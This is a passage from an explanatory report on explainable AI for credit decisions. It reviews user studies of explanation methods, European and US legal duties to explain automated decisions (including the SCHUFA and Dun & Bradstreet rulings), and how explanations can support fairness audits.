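| Spotting errors | Which of these refusals are mistakes? | Those of people who would have repaid |
| Deciding with the model's help | The model advises refusal. Would you lend? | Yes, if this person would repay |
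| Self-reported understanding | How well do you understand the model, from 1 to 7? | None |

Researchers use the term "forward simulation" for predicting a model's output and "counterfactual simulation" for predicting the effect of a change. In a counterfactual simulation, according to *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), participants see the original case, its output and its explanation, then predict the output for an altered case. Forward simulation needs more care because an explanation can reveal the answer. Someone who sees the base score and the SHAP values for a case can add them up to get the model's score without knowing anything else about the model.

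Self-reports are much easier to collect than test answers. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of systems that recommend things to groups, participants answered six questions that had correct answers and also rated statements such as "I can predict how the model will behave." They rated the statements before and after the six questions, but the analysis used only the later ratings, given when participants had just tried to make such predictions.

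### Predicting what a model will do

In 2020, Hase and Bansal ran simulation tests comparing several explanation methods on text and tabular data. They found clear benefits in only a few cases, one of which was LIME helping people predict the behavior of models of tabular data. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped them. The tests were influential, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) still follows their set-up.

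In 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Participants who could see the weights of a model with few features were better at predicting its outputs, but they did not follow its advice more closely. Seeing the weights also made them worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, possibly because they had too much information to take in.

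In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) ran a larger experiment comparing explanations that use weights with explanations that use rules. They trained one neural network to predict wine quality and another to predict whether mushrooms were edible, each from six features. They used surrogate models to explain the networks to 340 participants, who saw a set of weights, a decision tree or both. Over 27,600 trials, participants predicted the networks' outputs or changed one feature to get a different output.

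Weights helped most with wine, and the tree helped most with mushrooms. Bin Rawshan and colleagues say this is because wine quality depends more linearly on its features. This fits the earlier point that a surrogate's form has to suit the model it describes. Participants' predictions were also significantly worse when they had to recall the tree from memory than when they could read it. A bank that uses a tree to explain its model to loan officers should therefore keep the tree on their screens rather than rely on a training session.

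Participants did worse at changing an output than at predicting one, because they had to reason backwards from the result they wanted. In a preliminary study, 24 students described their reasoning aloud. When given weights, some estimated the total and others looked for the features that contributed most. When asked to change the output, some relied on whatever came to mind most easily, which was the least effective strategy in the main experiment.

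### Making better decisions

Most experiments on explanations for decision-makers measure whether people decide more accurately. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 such studies, all with yes-or-no decisions. The results are standardised mean differences, which divide the gap between two groups' average accuracy by the typical spread between individuals:

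| Comparison | Participants | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice with an explanation, against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice with an explanation, against AI advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If individual accuracy typically varied by about 10 percentage points, the advice and explanation together would raise accuracy by around five points, and the explanation would account for only about one of those.

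Even that estimate may be too high. Explanations had an effect of 0.05 in the studies with a low risk of bias, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and 0.28 in those with a high risk. An earlier meta-analysis of nine articles by Schemmer and colleagues also found a small effect that was not statistically significant.

Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but the intervals for the last two were wide. The effect of each type seems to depend on the task. Haag cites a study by Herm in which explanations of why a model had classified a medical image worked better than more detailed ones, and a study by Bauer and colleagues in which explanations of the same kind sometimes made investment decisions worse.

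Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report a more favourable result for explanations. Their meta-analysis, which AI agents conduct and update, covered 420 papers on generative AI by October 2026. People working with AI outperformed people working alone (effect size 0.53), and the gain was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). But the result for explanations comes from comparing different experiments, which may also have differed in their tasks, participants or AI systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn against interpreting it as causal. Haag's estimate is better evidence about the effect of explanations, because it compares people who received AI advice with explanations to people who received advice without them.

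A gain in accuracy doesn't prove that people understand the model better, because they may just be following it more often. Suppose that a loan officer reviews 100 applications and the model's advice is right on 80 of them:

| | Follows correct advice | Rejects wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without an explanation | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80 |
| With an explanation | 76 of 80 | 7 of 20 | 83 |

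The officer is more accurate with the explanation but catches fewer of the model's errors. In general, if an explanation makes people follow right and wrong advice more often by the same amount d, and the model is right in a proportion a of cases, their accuracy changes by

a × d − (1 − a) × d = (2a − 1) × d

This is positive whenever the model is right more than half the time. To beat the model, people have to reject its wrong advice often enough to make up for the correct advice they reject. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people usually don't manage this. In experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse by 0.35 than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

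Experiments that measure reliance on right and wrong advice separately often find over-reliance. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely more on its predictions. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, and average accuracy did not improve meaningfully. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) cite Bansal and colleagues (2021), who similarly found that explanations made people accept more wrong recommendations without improving the joint performance of people and AI.

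One reason is that people may not read explanations closely. Participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) often paid little attention to the explanations, especially when the AI agreed with them. Those with no knowledge of AI were easily persuaded to give up a correct answer for a misleading suggestion, while those with experience of AI were more sceptical. Decision subjects are more likely to resemble the first group.

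Providers may also be able to help people more simply, by showing how confident the model is. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes research in which explanations of individual predictions did not significantly improve performance compared with showing the model's confidence alone.

### Feeling that one understands

Explanations increase people's sense of understanding much more readily than they improve performance. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) gave people charts that explained a model's decisions, with or without a written commentary from a language model. The commentary significantly raised how well people thought they understood the decisions and how much they trusted the AI. A one-point rise in perceived understanding went with a rise of about 0.7 points in trust. These ratings don't show whether participants could have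 predicted the model's decisions.

People are poor judges of their own understanding even without AI. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), cited in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024), tested people's understanding of everyday objects by how well they could explain them, and found that people consistently overestimated their understanding.

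An explanation may raise self-reported understanding even when it has no useful content. Psychologists call such explanations placebic. "The model considered your financial circumstances and reached a decision" is placebic because it would not help anyone predict what the bank will do. Lukassen and colleagues cite experiments by Shymanski and colleagues in which people found placebic explanations as satisfying as ones they could act on. In Lukassen and colleagues' own tests, where language models read the explanations instead of people, extra text raised confidence but not accuracy.

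In self-reports, people can also rate an explanation lower because its provider is honest about its limits. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) examined what happens when people draw conclusions that a local explanation doesn't support. Telling people about the explanation's limits seemed to make its gaps more noticeable, and those shown feature attributions then felt that it lacked detail. Directing them to further information that answered their question removed this drawback. A bank that judged its explanations only by customer satisfaction might drop the warning about limits, even though it prevents people from drawing unsupported conclusions.

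Trust is also a poor substitute for understanding. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reports a comparison in which perceived explainability correlated strongly with people's trust but only modestly with their accuracy. Much of the research on trust also relies on what people say. Of the 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), 60 measured trust mainly with surveys and questionnaires.

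### Accepting an unfavourable court decision

In November 2026, University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin publicised a study of how explanations affect people who lose in court. According to a press release, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, 859 adults in the UK imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the third received no explanation. Participants answered on seven-point scales:

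| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked), 4.33 (how it reached the recommendation) |

The researchers attribute the rise in trust to a stronger sense that the process was fair. The most important part of this was feeling respected, which accounted for 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says explanations show people that the court takes their concerns seriously.

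Courts have good reasons to want this effect. If a ruling is right, an explanation that persuades the losing party to accept it can spare them a pointless appeal. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* argues that being able to contest a decision corrects errors and respects the dignity of the people involved, and an explanation may contribute to that dignity even when nobody appeals.

Explanations could also lead people to accept rulings that are wrong. A losing party can't use a general account of how an AI works to check whether the AI made a mistake in their case. Yet the general account reduced the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as the 0.93 points for the account of the recommendation. This suggests that most of the effect did not come from information that would help people judge the ruling.

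Suppose the bank refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them by mistake, and 40% of each group would appeal without an explanation. If an explanation reduces all appeals by a quarter, 30 of the wrongly refused applicants appeal instead of 40. An explanation that helped people judge the decision would reduce appeals among the 900 correctly refused applicants and increase them among the 100 wrongly refused. To tell these effects apart, an experiment has to include both correct and incorrect decisions and compare the appeals against each.

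The Dublin figures also come from imagined cases. On average, participants who received an explanation still leaned towards appealing, and real litigants would have to consider costs, legal advice and what they stood to lose. The study therefore shows that explanations can make people more accepting, but not how many real appeals they would prevent.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

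Most papers on explainability don't report an experiment with people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. The researchers read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of all the papers, had tested an explanation method on people.

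The true share is probably higher, because the search would have missed any paper that described its experiment in other words or only in the main text, and the total includes papers that did not propose a method. Suh and colleagues also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which about one in five included an evaluation with users. But even if the true count were ten times the 128 found, only 7% of the papers would have included a test of their methods on people.

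Some of the 128 tests were weak. Thirteen papers did not say how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Many tests only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or only compared it with an obviously bad alternative.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

Since the measures can move in different directions, a claim that an explanation "improves understanding" is too vague to test. Speith and colleagues propose defining understanding by what a person can do with a system. They distinguish six groups of abilities and arrange them roughly from the least to the most demanding. Applied to the loan model, with the evidence for each, these are:

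| Ability | Example | Evidence from experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising | Seeing that "income: −0.2" means that income lowered the score | Most studies take this for granted |
| Assessing | Noticing that a refusal is unreasonable | LIME helped people choose between classifiers, but visible weights made large mistakes harder to notice |
| Predicting | Knowing whether the model will approve the next applicant | Weights help when the model is close to linear, and rules when it is less so |
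| Intervening | Finding a change that would lead to approval, or correcting the model | People find this harder than predicting with both weights and rules; LIME helped them improve a text classifier |
| Explaining | Saying why the model refused someone | LIME helped people find out why an image classifier was failing |
| Designing | Specifying a model that meets stated requirements | Speith and colleagues know of no experiments |

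Ribeiro and colleagues ran these tests of LIME on their own method, so more independent tests would make the evidence stronger.

The ranking is only approximate. Speith and colleagues accept that someone may have a more demanding ability without a simpler one. For example, a developer may know how to explain the loan model but not know enough about lending to recognise an unreasonable refusal. People can also learn to predict a model just by watching it, so a loan officer who has seen thousands of decisions may be able to guess the next one without being able to say why.

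The main advantage of this approach is that it connects the test to the explanation's purpose. In an example from Speith and colleagues, a rejected job applicant who suspects discrimination needs to assess whether protected characteristics affected the decision. An auditor needs to assess the system's results as a whole and predict whether they will stay within the standard. A developer who finds the system unfair needs to intervene. An experiment on whether explanations improve recruiters' decisions would not test any of these abilities.

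A refused loan applicant needs to be able to say why the bank refused her and find a change that would lead to approval. Counterfactual explanations are meant to help with this, but there is little evidence on how well they work. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024), a survey written in 2022, lists sixteen user studies of local feature importance but only four of counterfactual or contrastive explanations. Haag's result of −0.02 concerns people who use a model to make decisions about something other than themselves, so it is weak evidence about applicants. Haag also cites work by Kuhl and colleagues suggesting that counterfactuals can help people who are exploring or learning.

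Counterfactuals are easy to read, so a useful experiment would test what people infer from them. The bank could tell applicants that an income of 45 would have been enough with a debt of 10, then ask whether it would also be enough with a debt of 12. The correct answer is no, because the score would be 0.4. Anyone who answered yes would have understood the sentence but might take on more debt before applying again and be rejected.

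## What makes automated decisions transparent, and what does the law require?

Much of the information that transparency covers is outside the model. A refused loan applicant can have a clear and accurate explanation of her score and still know very little about how the bank makes its decisions. The loan formula doesn't show why the bank set the threshold at 0.5 or whether a loan officer could have overruled the result.

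### The model and the process around it

Five facts about the process matter for most automated decisions. The bank might disclose them like this:

| Fact | Example of a disclosure |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The bank designed the score for consumer loans of up to 20,000 euros |
| Data | It set the weights using loans from 2015 to 2020, almost all of them to employees |
| Threshold | The credit committee chose 0.5 to keep defaults at about one in twenty |
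| Human role | A loan officer reviews scores between 0.45 and 0.55 and can overrule the model |
| Known error rates | 4% of approved employees default, compared with 9% of approved self-employed people |

Nobody could work these out from the formula. A self-employed applicant who read the second and last rows could reasonably ask whether the model suits people like her, even though the same formula applies to everyone.

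The threshold depends on what the bank earns and loses on loans as well as on the model's predictions. Suppose the bank once lent to 100 people with scores between 0.4 and 0.5, and 85 of them repaid. If the bank earns 2,000 euros on each repaid loan and loses 10,000 on each default, it made 20,000 euros on this group and could lower the threshold to 0.4. If it loses 12,000 euros on each default, it lost 10,000 euros on the group. The model is the same in both cases, so explaining it would not show a regulator which figures the bank used.

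The human role affects how much harm a secret model can do. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, contrasts two cases. American courts accepted the secrecy of COMPAS where the decision had a separate rationale. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials followed opaque risk assessments "because computer said so", which contributed to discrimination against families.

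An organisation can disclose its process without an explanation technique. The European Data Protection Board endorses guidelines under which organisations should tell people what categories of data they use and why these are relevant, how they build a profile, and how they use it in the decision. Someone at the organisation has to write this information down, as LIME and SHAP cannot produce it.

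### Documents that disclose the process

Model cards are the best-known voluntary transparency tool. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed them in 2019 as short documents that developers publish alongside their models. A card lists the model's intended uses, training and test data, known limitations and performance for different groups of people. A bank considering buying a scoring model could learn from the card that the developer never tested it on self-employed people. But a card describes the model as the developer released it, so it can't show what threshold a bank chose.

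The EU's AI Act makes several kinds of documentation compulsory for high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. The Act calls the organisation that develops a system its "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer". A bank that buys its model is therefore a deployer, although it is the bank that explains decisions to applicants. Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, list the duties article by article. The main documents are:

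| Document | Main readers | What it discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Deployers | Purpose, accuracy, limitations, known risks, how to interpret the output |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Authorities | Design choices, training data, tests and their results |
| Logs (Article 12) | Developer, deployer, authorities on request | Events recorded while the system was running |
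| Entry in the EU database (Article 49) | Mostly the public | Who developed the system, its purpose, a short description of its data and logic |

The most detailed documents are generally available to the fewest people. An applicant can look up the database entry to learn that the scoring system exists and what it is for, but she has no right to see the technical documentation, which contains the test results. Some cities have voluntarily gone further. Since 2020, Amsterdam and Helsinki have published registers of the algorithms they use, with descriptions written for residents.

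Of these documents, only the logs cover an individual refusal, and the applicant can't read them. She therefore needs a legal right to an explanation of her own case.

### When a score counts as a decision

The GDPR contains the oldest of the European duties. Article 22 protects people from decisions that rest "solely on automated processing" and affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

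Article 15(1)(h) also gives people subject to such a decision the right to request "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and expected consequences of the processing. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of the GDPR's non-binding introduction, so scholars disagreed for years about whether the regulation contained a right to an explanation of a particular decision or only to general information.

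The word "solely" seemed to leave a gap, because many lenders buy scores from credit agencies. A lender could say that its own staff made the decision and that it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score. The agency knew, but could say it hadn't decided anything. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed much of this gap in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). It held that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. The duty to explain then falls on the agency, which has the information.

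Under the ruling, whether a lender draws strongly on a score is still a question of fact. A bank that refuses nearly everyone whose score is below a threshold clearly does. It is less clear whether a loan officer does when they read the score together with bank statements and an employer's letter, and often depart from it. Because the answer depends on the human's role in the decision, an applicant may need information about the process to find out whether she has a right to information about the model.

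### The Dun & Bradstreet case

The CJEU explained what "meaningful information" is in a case about a refused mobile phone contract. An Austrian operator refused a customer, identified in the judgment as CK, a contract worth 10 euros a month, based on an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was in fact good.

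CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic. The agency appealed, citing trade secrecy. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), Austria's Federal Administrative Court found in October 2019 that the agency had broken the law. The agency had told CK her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but this did not enable her to understand how it had arrived at the score. The City of Vienna then declined to enforce the decision because it thought the agency had already done enough. CK went to court again, and the court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose.

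The expert's minimum list consisted of CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the formula assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check the accuracy of this information, the agency should also list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

For the refused loan applicant, the equivalent would be her income of 30 and debt of 10, the formula, the amounts of −0.2 and −0.1, and other people's scores. She could then recalculate her own score of 0.2 and look for signs that the bank had scored others with a different formula. The expert's list is therefore closer to what an auditor needs than to an ordinary explanation.

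In February 2025, the CJEU set a different standard. The organisation must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither an algorithm on its own nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is as concise and intelligible as the GDPR requires.

A formula can still be useful. The loan formula fits on one line, and with a sentence or two of commentary it would probably satisfy the court, whereas the weights of a neural network would not.

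The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, also suggests counterfactual explanations but does not require them. It states that telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result "could in particular be appropriate". It does not specify how many alternatives to give or which ones. One counterfactual may not be enough. For example, "An income of 45 would have been sufficient" shows that the bank used income, but not that it used debt. To meet the court's standard, the bank should at least also list the data it used and state whether each item raised or lowered the score.

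The ruling also makes it harder to defend a narrower approach some national courts took. Górski reports that an Amsterdam appeal court and Austria's Federal Administrative Court had considered it enough to disclose the weights of the factors across all cases. For the loan formula, these weights also explain each individual case. But for the neural network that refuses everyone from one district, the average weights would make the district look minor, so a resident would not learn why the bank refused her.

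Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access where it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. An organisation that invokes trade secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests in each case. The authority or court can therefore receive the complete formula and check it, even if the applicant receives only a simplified account.

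### Duties in the AI Act and in credit law

Article 13 of the AI Act requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) reads the draft version as requiring transparency about how a system functions, not an explanation in the computer scientist's sense. The final version is slightly more specific, requiring the instructions for use to describe, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. A developer could still comply without offering SHAP values or anything similar.

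Article 86 lets people ask the deployer of a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision that relies on the system's output if they believe the decision significantly harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. *Déjà vu?* compares this right with the GDPR, which focuses on the logic of the processing. Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes with a system's help, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only those based solely on automated processing.

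Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it does not cover consumer credit, because Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive already provides that right. Under the directive, consumers can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of their creditworthiness assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. They can also express their point of view and request a review. These rights apply whenever the assessment "involves" automated processing, so an applicant doesn't have to show that the bank drew strongly on a score.

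In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses an application to send a notice with the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Stating that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The official commentary says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and that the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against them. A lender could therefore meet the requirement by giving "income" as a reason, without mentioning the 45 thousand that would have been enough.

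The commentary also suggests two ways of choosing the reasons, and the law accepts both. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of people who only just passed. For a weighted sum, the first method gives the same result as SHAP with the average applicant as the baseline. The refused applicant's income puts her 0.2 below the average score and her debt puts her 0.1 below, so income is the main reason. But suppose the people who only just passed had an average income of 35 and an average debt of 6, which gives a score of exactly 0.5. By the second method, her income puts her 0.1 below that score and her debt puts her 0.2 below, so debt becomes the main reason.

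### Which duties apply in December 2026

The GDPR has applied since May 2018, and American lenders have had to give reasons since the 1970s. The Consumer Credit Directive required member states to apply their national versions from 20 November 2026. The directive's new right to an explanation is therefore at most about two weeks old, and consumers in countries that are late may have to wait for it.

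The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. National Law Review and the Slovenian regulator AKOS, in its *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, both give 2 December 2027 as the new date for credit assessment and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Article 13 and the documentation duties therefore do not yet bind the developers of credit models.

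It is less certain when Article 86 starts to apply. A consumer guide from Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium, gives the date as 2 August 2026, but the guide predates the amendment. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from the rules for high-risk systems, so postponing those rules does not necessarily postpone Article 86. But it covers only decisions that rely on high-risk systems, and a deployer could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

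### Matching techniques to duties

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) identifies the properties that the law requires of an explanation, then ranks methods by how well they provide those properties. One such property is faithfulness, meaning that the explanation correctly reflects the model. The paper notes that an explanation is still faithful if it correctly shows a model to be discriminatory. A bank could therefore fulfil its duty to explain by giving an explanation that reveals it broke a different law.

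For the duties above, a reasonable match is:

| Duty | Recipient | What could meet it | Applies now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Person concerned | List of the data used, several counterfactuals, attributions with a stated baseline | Yes |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Consumer | The same, plus the model's error rates and how the score affected the decision | Yes, through national law |
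| AI Act, Article 13 | Deployer | Global summaries, error rates by group, the domain of any surrogate, training in how to read local explanations | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Person affected | Description of the human role, main reasons for the decision | Uncertain |
| Regulation B | US credit applicant | Attributions compared with an average | Yes |

An interpretable-by-design model makes all of these requirements easier to meet, because the bank can derive all the required information about the model from the model itself. Górski cites research finding that banks tend to prefer simpler models that are accurate enough. But they use the interpretability mainly to improve the models internally rather than to inform customers.

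No technique in the table can produce everything a legal duty requires. Half of Article 86, for example, concerns the system's role in the decision procedure. If a loan officer approves only one in a hundred of the applicants whom the model would refuse, that figure is better evidence of the system's role than any analysis of the model.

### When the two sides want different things

Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations can't achieve the purpose of these laws. They distinguish cooperative contexts, such as debugging, where everyone wants the most informative explanation, from adversarial ones, where the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests. For example, a refused applicant may want to show that the bank discriminated against her, so the bank has an incentive to choose an explanation that gives her nothing to challenge.

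The bank also chooses the method, the baseline, the neighbourhood and the counterfactual. With dozens or hundreds of features, these choices can produce very different explanations of the same decision. Each explanation is correct by its own rules, and outsiders have no agreed standard for calling one wrong. The bank can therefore choose among them without manipulating the model or the method, although it might do that as well.

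Bordt and colleagues argue that checking the explanations does not solve the problem. An examiner can usually do no more than confirm that an explanation is consistent with the decision. An examiner with enough access to do more could test the model's decisions directly and would not need the explanation. They conclude that lawmakers should state what they want to achieve and consider other ways of achieving it. If society is unwilling to leave any discretion to organisations that use black boxes, it has to prohibit black boxes and require interpretable or otherwise constrained models.

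The argument is strongest for feature attributions. A counterfactual is a definite claim that can be tested. If the bank tells the applicant that an income of 45 would have been enough, an authority can submit her application with that income to the same model and see whether it is approved. But the bank can still choose which true counterfactual to send. It might mention her income and leave out a change of address that would also have led to approval.

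Lawmakers can reduce this discretion by fixing some of the choices in advance. They could require one counterfactual for each feature that a person can change, or prescribe the baseline for attributions. Regulation B limits the discretion somewhat, but its commentary still lets the bank name either income or debt as the applicant's main problem.

The parties' interests sometimes partly align. A bank may want a refused applicant to return with a higher income, which gives it good reason to advise her honestly about recourse. It has much less reason to help her prove discrimination. The objection is also weaker for Article 13, because developers generally want deployers to use their systems well. Bordt and colleagues treat developers and deployers as one side because their interests typically align.

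Good intentions would not remove every difficulty, because the limits that Günther and colleagues proved also apply to honest providers.

### Explanation or justification

Górski instead objects that technical explanations address the wrong question. Developers created these methods for their own purposes, and lawyers who saw the results in earlier experiments by Górski and colleagues were unsure how to interpret them. Górski concludes that a bank can formally comply with a duty to explain without giving the consumer anything to act on, and calls this a "regulatory fiction".

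The proposed alternative rests on a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone arrived at a conclusion) and the context of justification (the reasons that support it). A judge has to state the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, but doesn't have to describe the brain activity that led to the decision. Polish courts may rely on expert witnesses, but they can't justify a judgment only by stating that an expert reached this conclusion. Górski thinks a bank that uses a credit score should likewise have to give its own reasons.

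A justification for the refused applicant might state that her payslips show an income of 30, that she already owes 10, and that this combination is too risky under the bank's lending rules. It would also give the grounds for those rules and cite the provisions that allow the bank to consider these data. She could challenge any part of this, for example by showing that she has already repaid half of the debt.

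*An Uninterpretable Right* makes a related criticism, calling the right to an explanation a "reassuring but ultimately misleading response" to a mismatch between legal and machine reasoning. It discusses the Dun & Bradstreet ruling and argues that counterfactuals do not supply a legal justification. For example, telling an applicant that "an income of 45 would have been enough" shows where the boundary is, but not why the bank is entitled to put it there.

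A justification may have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. The bank could convincingly cite an applicant's debts when the network refused her because of her district. The CJEU's standard rules this out, since it requires an account of the principles "actually applied". Somebody still has to examine the model to find out whether the bank's reasons are the real ones, so a justification needs to be backed by a faithful technical explanation or a direct test. Górski is exploring the use of language models to write justifications, with logical rules as a safeguard. Checking is especially important in this case, because explanations written by language models led people to rely more on wrong predictions in the experiments described earlier.

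Other researchers think that explanation methods can serve the law if people design them with legal requirements in mind. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) derives requirements from company directors' duties, data protection law, and product safety and liability law. It concludes that each area requires different properties and that current methods do not fully provide them. The methods fall short mainly in correctness and in estimating how confident one can be in an explanation. In 2026, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber published a systematic review of what they call the "translation gap" between law and XAI.

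Lawyers can also narrow the gap through interpretation. In MediaLaws' *The AI Act's Right to Explanation*, Simona Demkova considers the wording of Article 86 inadequate. But she argues that courts could read it in light of its purpose and the rights to good administration and an effective remedy in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, particularly when a public authority made the decision. Courts can also build on existing case law. In *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, Metikoš and Ausloos examine GDPR disputes from across the EU and find that they raise questions about scope, content and competing interests that will come up again under the AI Act.

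Hummel and colleagues, a team of lawyers and engineers, studied a system that predicts how long patients will stay in intensive care, to help coordinators decide whom to move when beds run out. They found that explanation methods can contribute to transparency and human oversight, but that full compliance also requires risk management, technical standards and legal assessments. They also note that the Act mostly regulates developers and deployers and contains little about the needs of clinicians or patients. The study supports the use of explanations under Article 13, but it is weaker evidence about refused loans, because the developers and clinicians shared a goal.

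## Can explanations support an audit?

A bank that has to explain its refusals can still send explanations that are selective or false, so a supervisor may want an independent auditor to examine the model. An honest explanation can greatly reduce the auditor's work, because it may contain information that would otherwise take hundreds of queries to collect. But the explanation usually comes from the organisation under audit, and checking it can take more effort than testing the model directly.

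### What an audit needs

An auditor needs a standard, independent evidence, enough access to the model and a test that someone else can repeat. The bank's standard might be a maximum gap of five percentage points between the approval rates of men and women. "Treat applicants fairly" is too vague, because two auditors could reach opposite verdicts from the same figures. Explanations can make a test harder to repeat, since the feature that SHAP ranks first can change between runs.

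Evidence is independent if the auditor chose the queries or can check the records. Independence also depends on who pays the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* distinguishes internal auditors, who belong to the audited organisation; external auditors, whom it hires; and third-party auditors, such as regulators and journalists, whom it does not hire.

The same paper treats an audit as a statistical test in which the law's presumption determines whether the auditor must prove a breach or the bank must prove compliance. Suppose an auditor finds that the bank approved 62% of 1,000 male applicants and 54% of 1,000 female applicants. The gap is 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3.7 to 12.3. Because that interval includes the five-point limit, neither the auditor nor the bank could meet its burden of proof. With 5,000 applicants of each sex and the same approval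 rates, the interval would run from 6.1 to 9.9, and the auditor would have proved a breach.

Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who use automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor. The rules require enough data to make the audit "statistically significant" but don't specify which hypothesis the auditor should try to reject, so it's unclear whether the auditor should presume compliance. If the law presumes compliance, an employer gains by releasing as little data as possible, since a small sample rarely proves a breach.

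### Comparing outcomes by group

An audit of a hiring tool under Local Law 144 requires the tool's decisions and each person's group, but no explanation of the decisions. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects and divides it by the highest share for any group. For the bank's figures above, this gives 54/62, or 0.87.

Looking inside a model adds little to a test that compares its average predictions for two groups. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers and measured the gap between each one's average predictions for two groups. They trained other neural networks to act as auditors and estimate the gap using 4 to 100 queries. More queries reduced the average error of the estimates by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditing network was large enough. Access to the classifiers' internals reduced it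 by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is to be expected, because the gap is the difference between two averages of the outputs.

### Testing whether a feature matters

A gap in approval rates doesn't show what caused it. The bank's model might use sex directly, or women might have lower incomes on average. To find out whether the model uses sex, the auditor can submit pairs of applications that differ only in that feature. If a share ε of all such pairs would get two different decisions, the probability that n random pairs include at least one of them is

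1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

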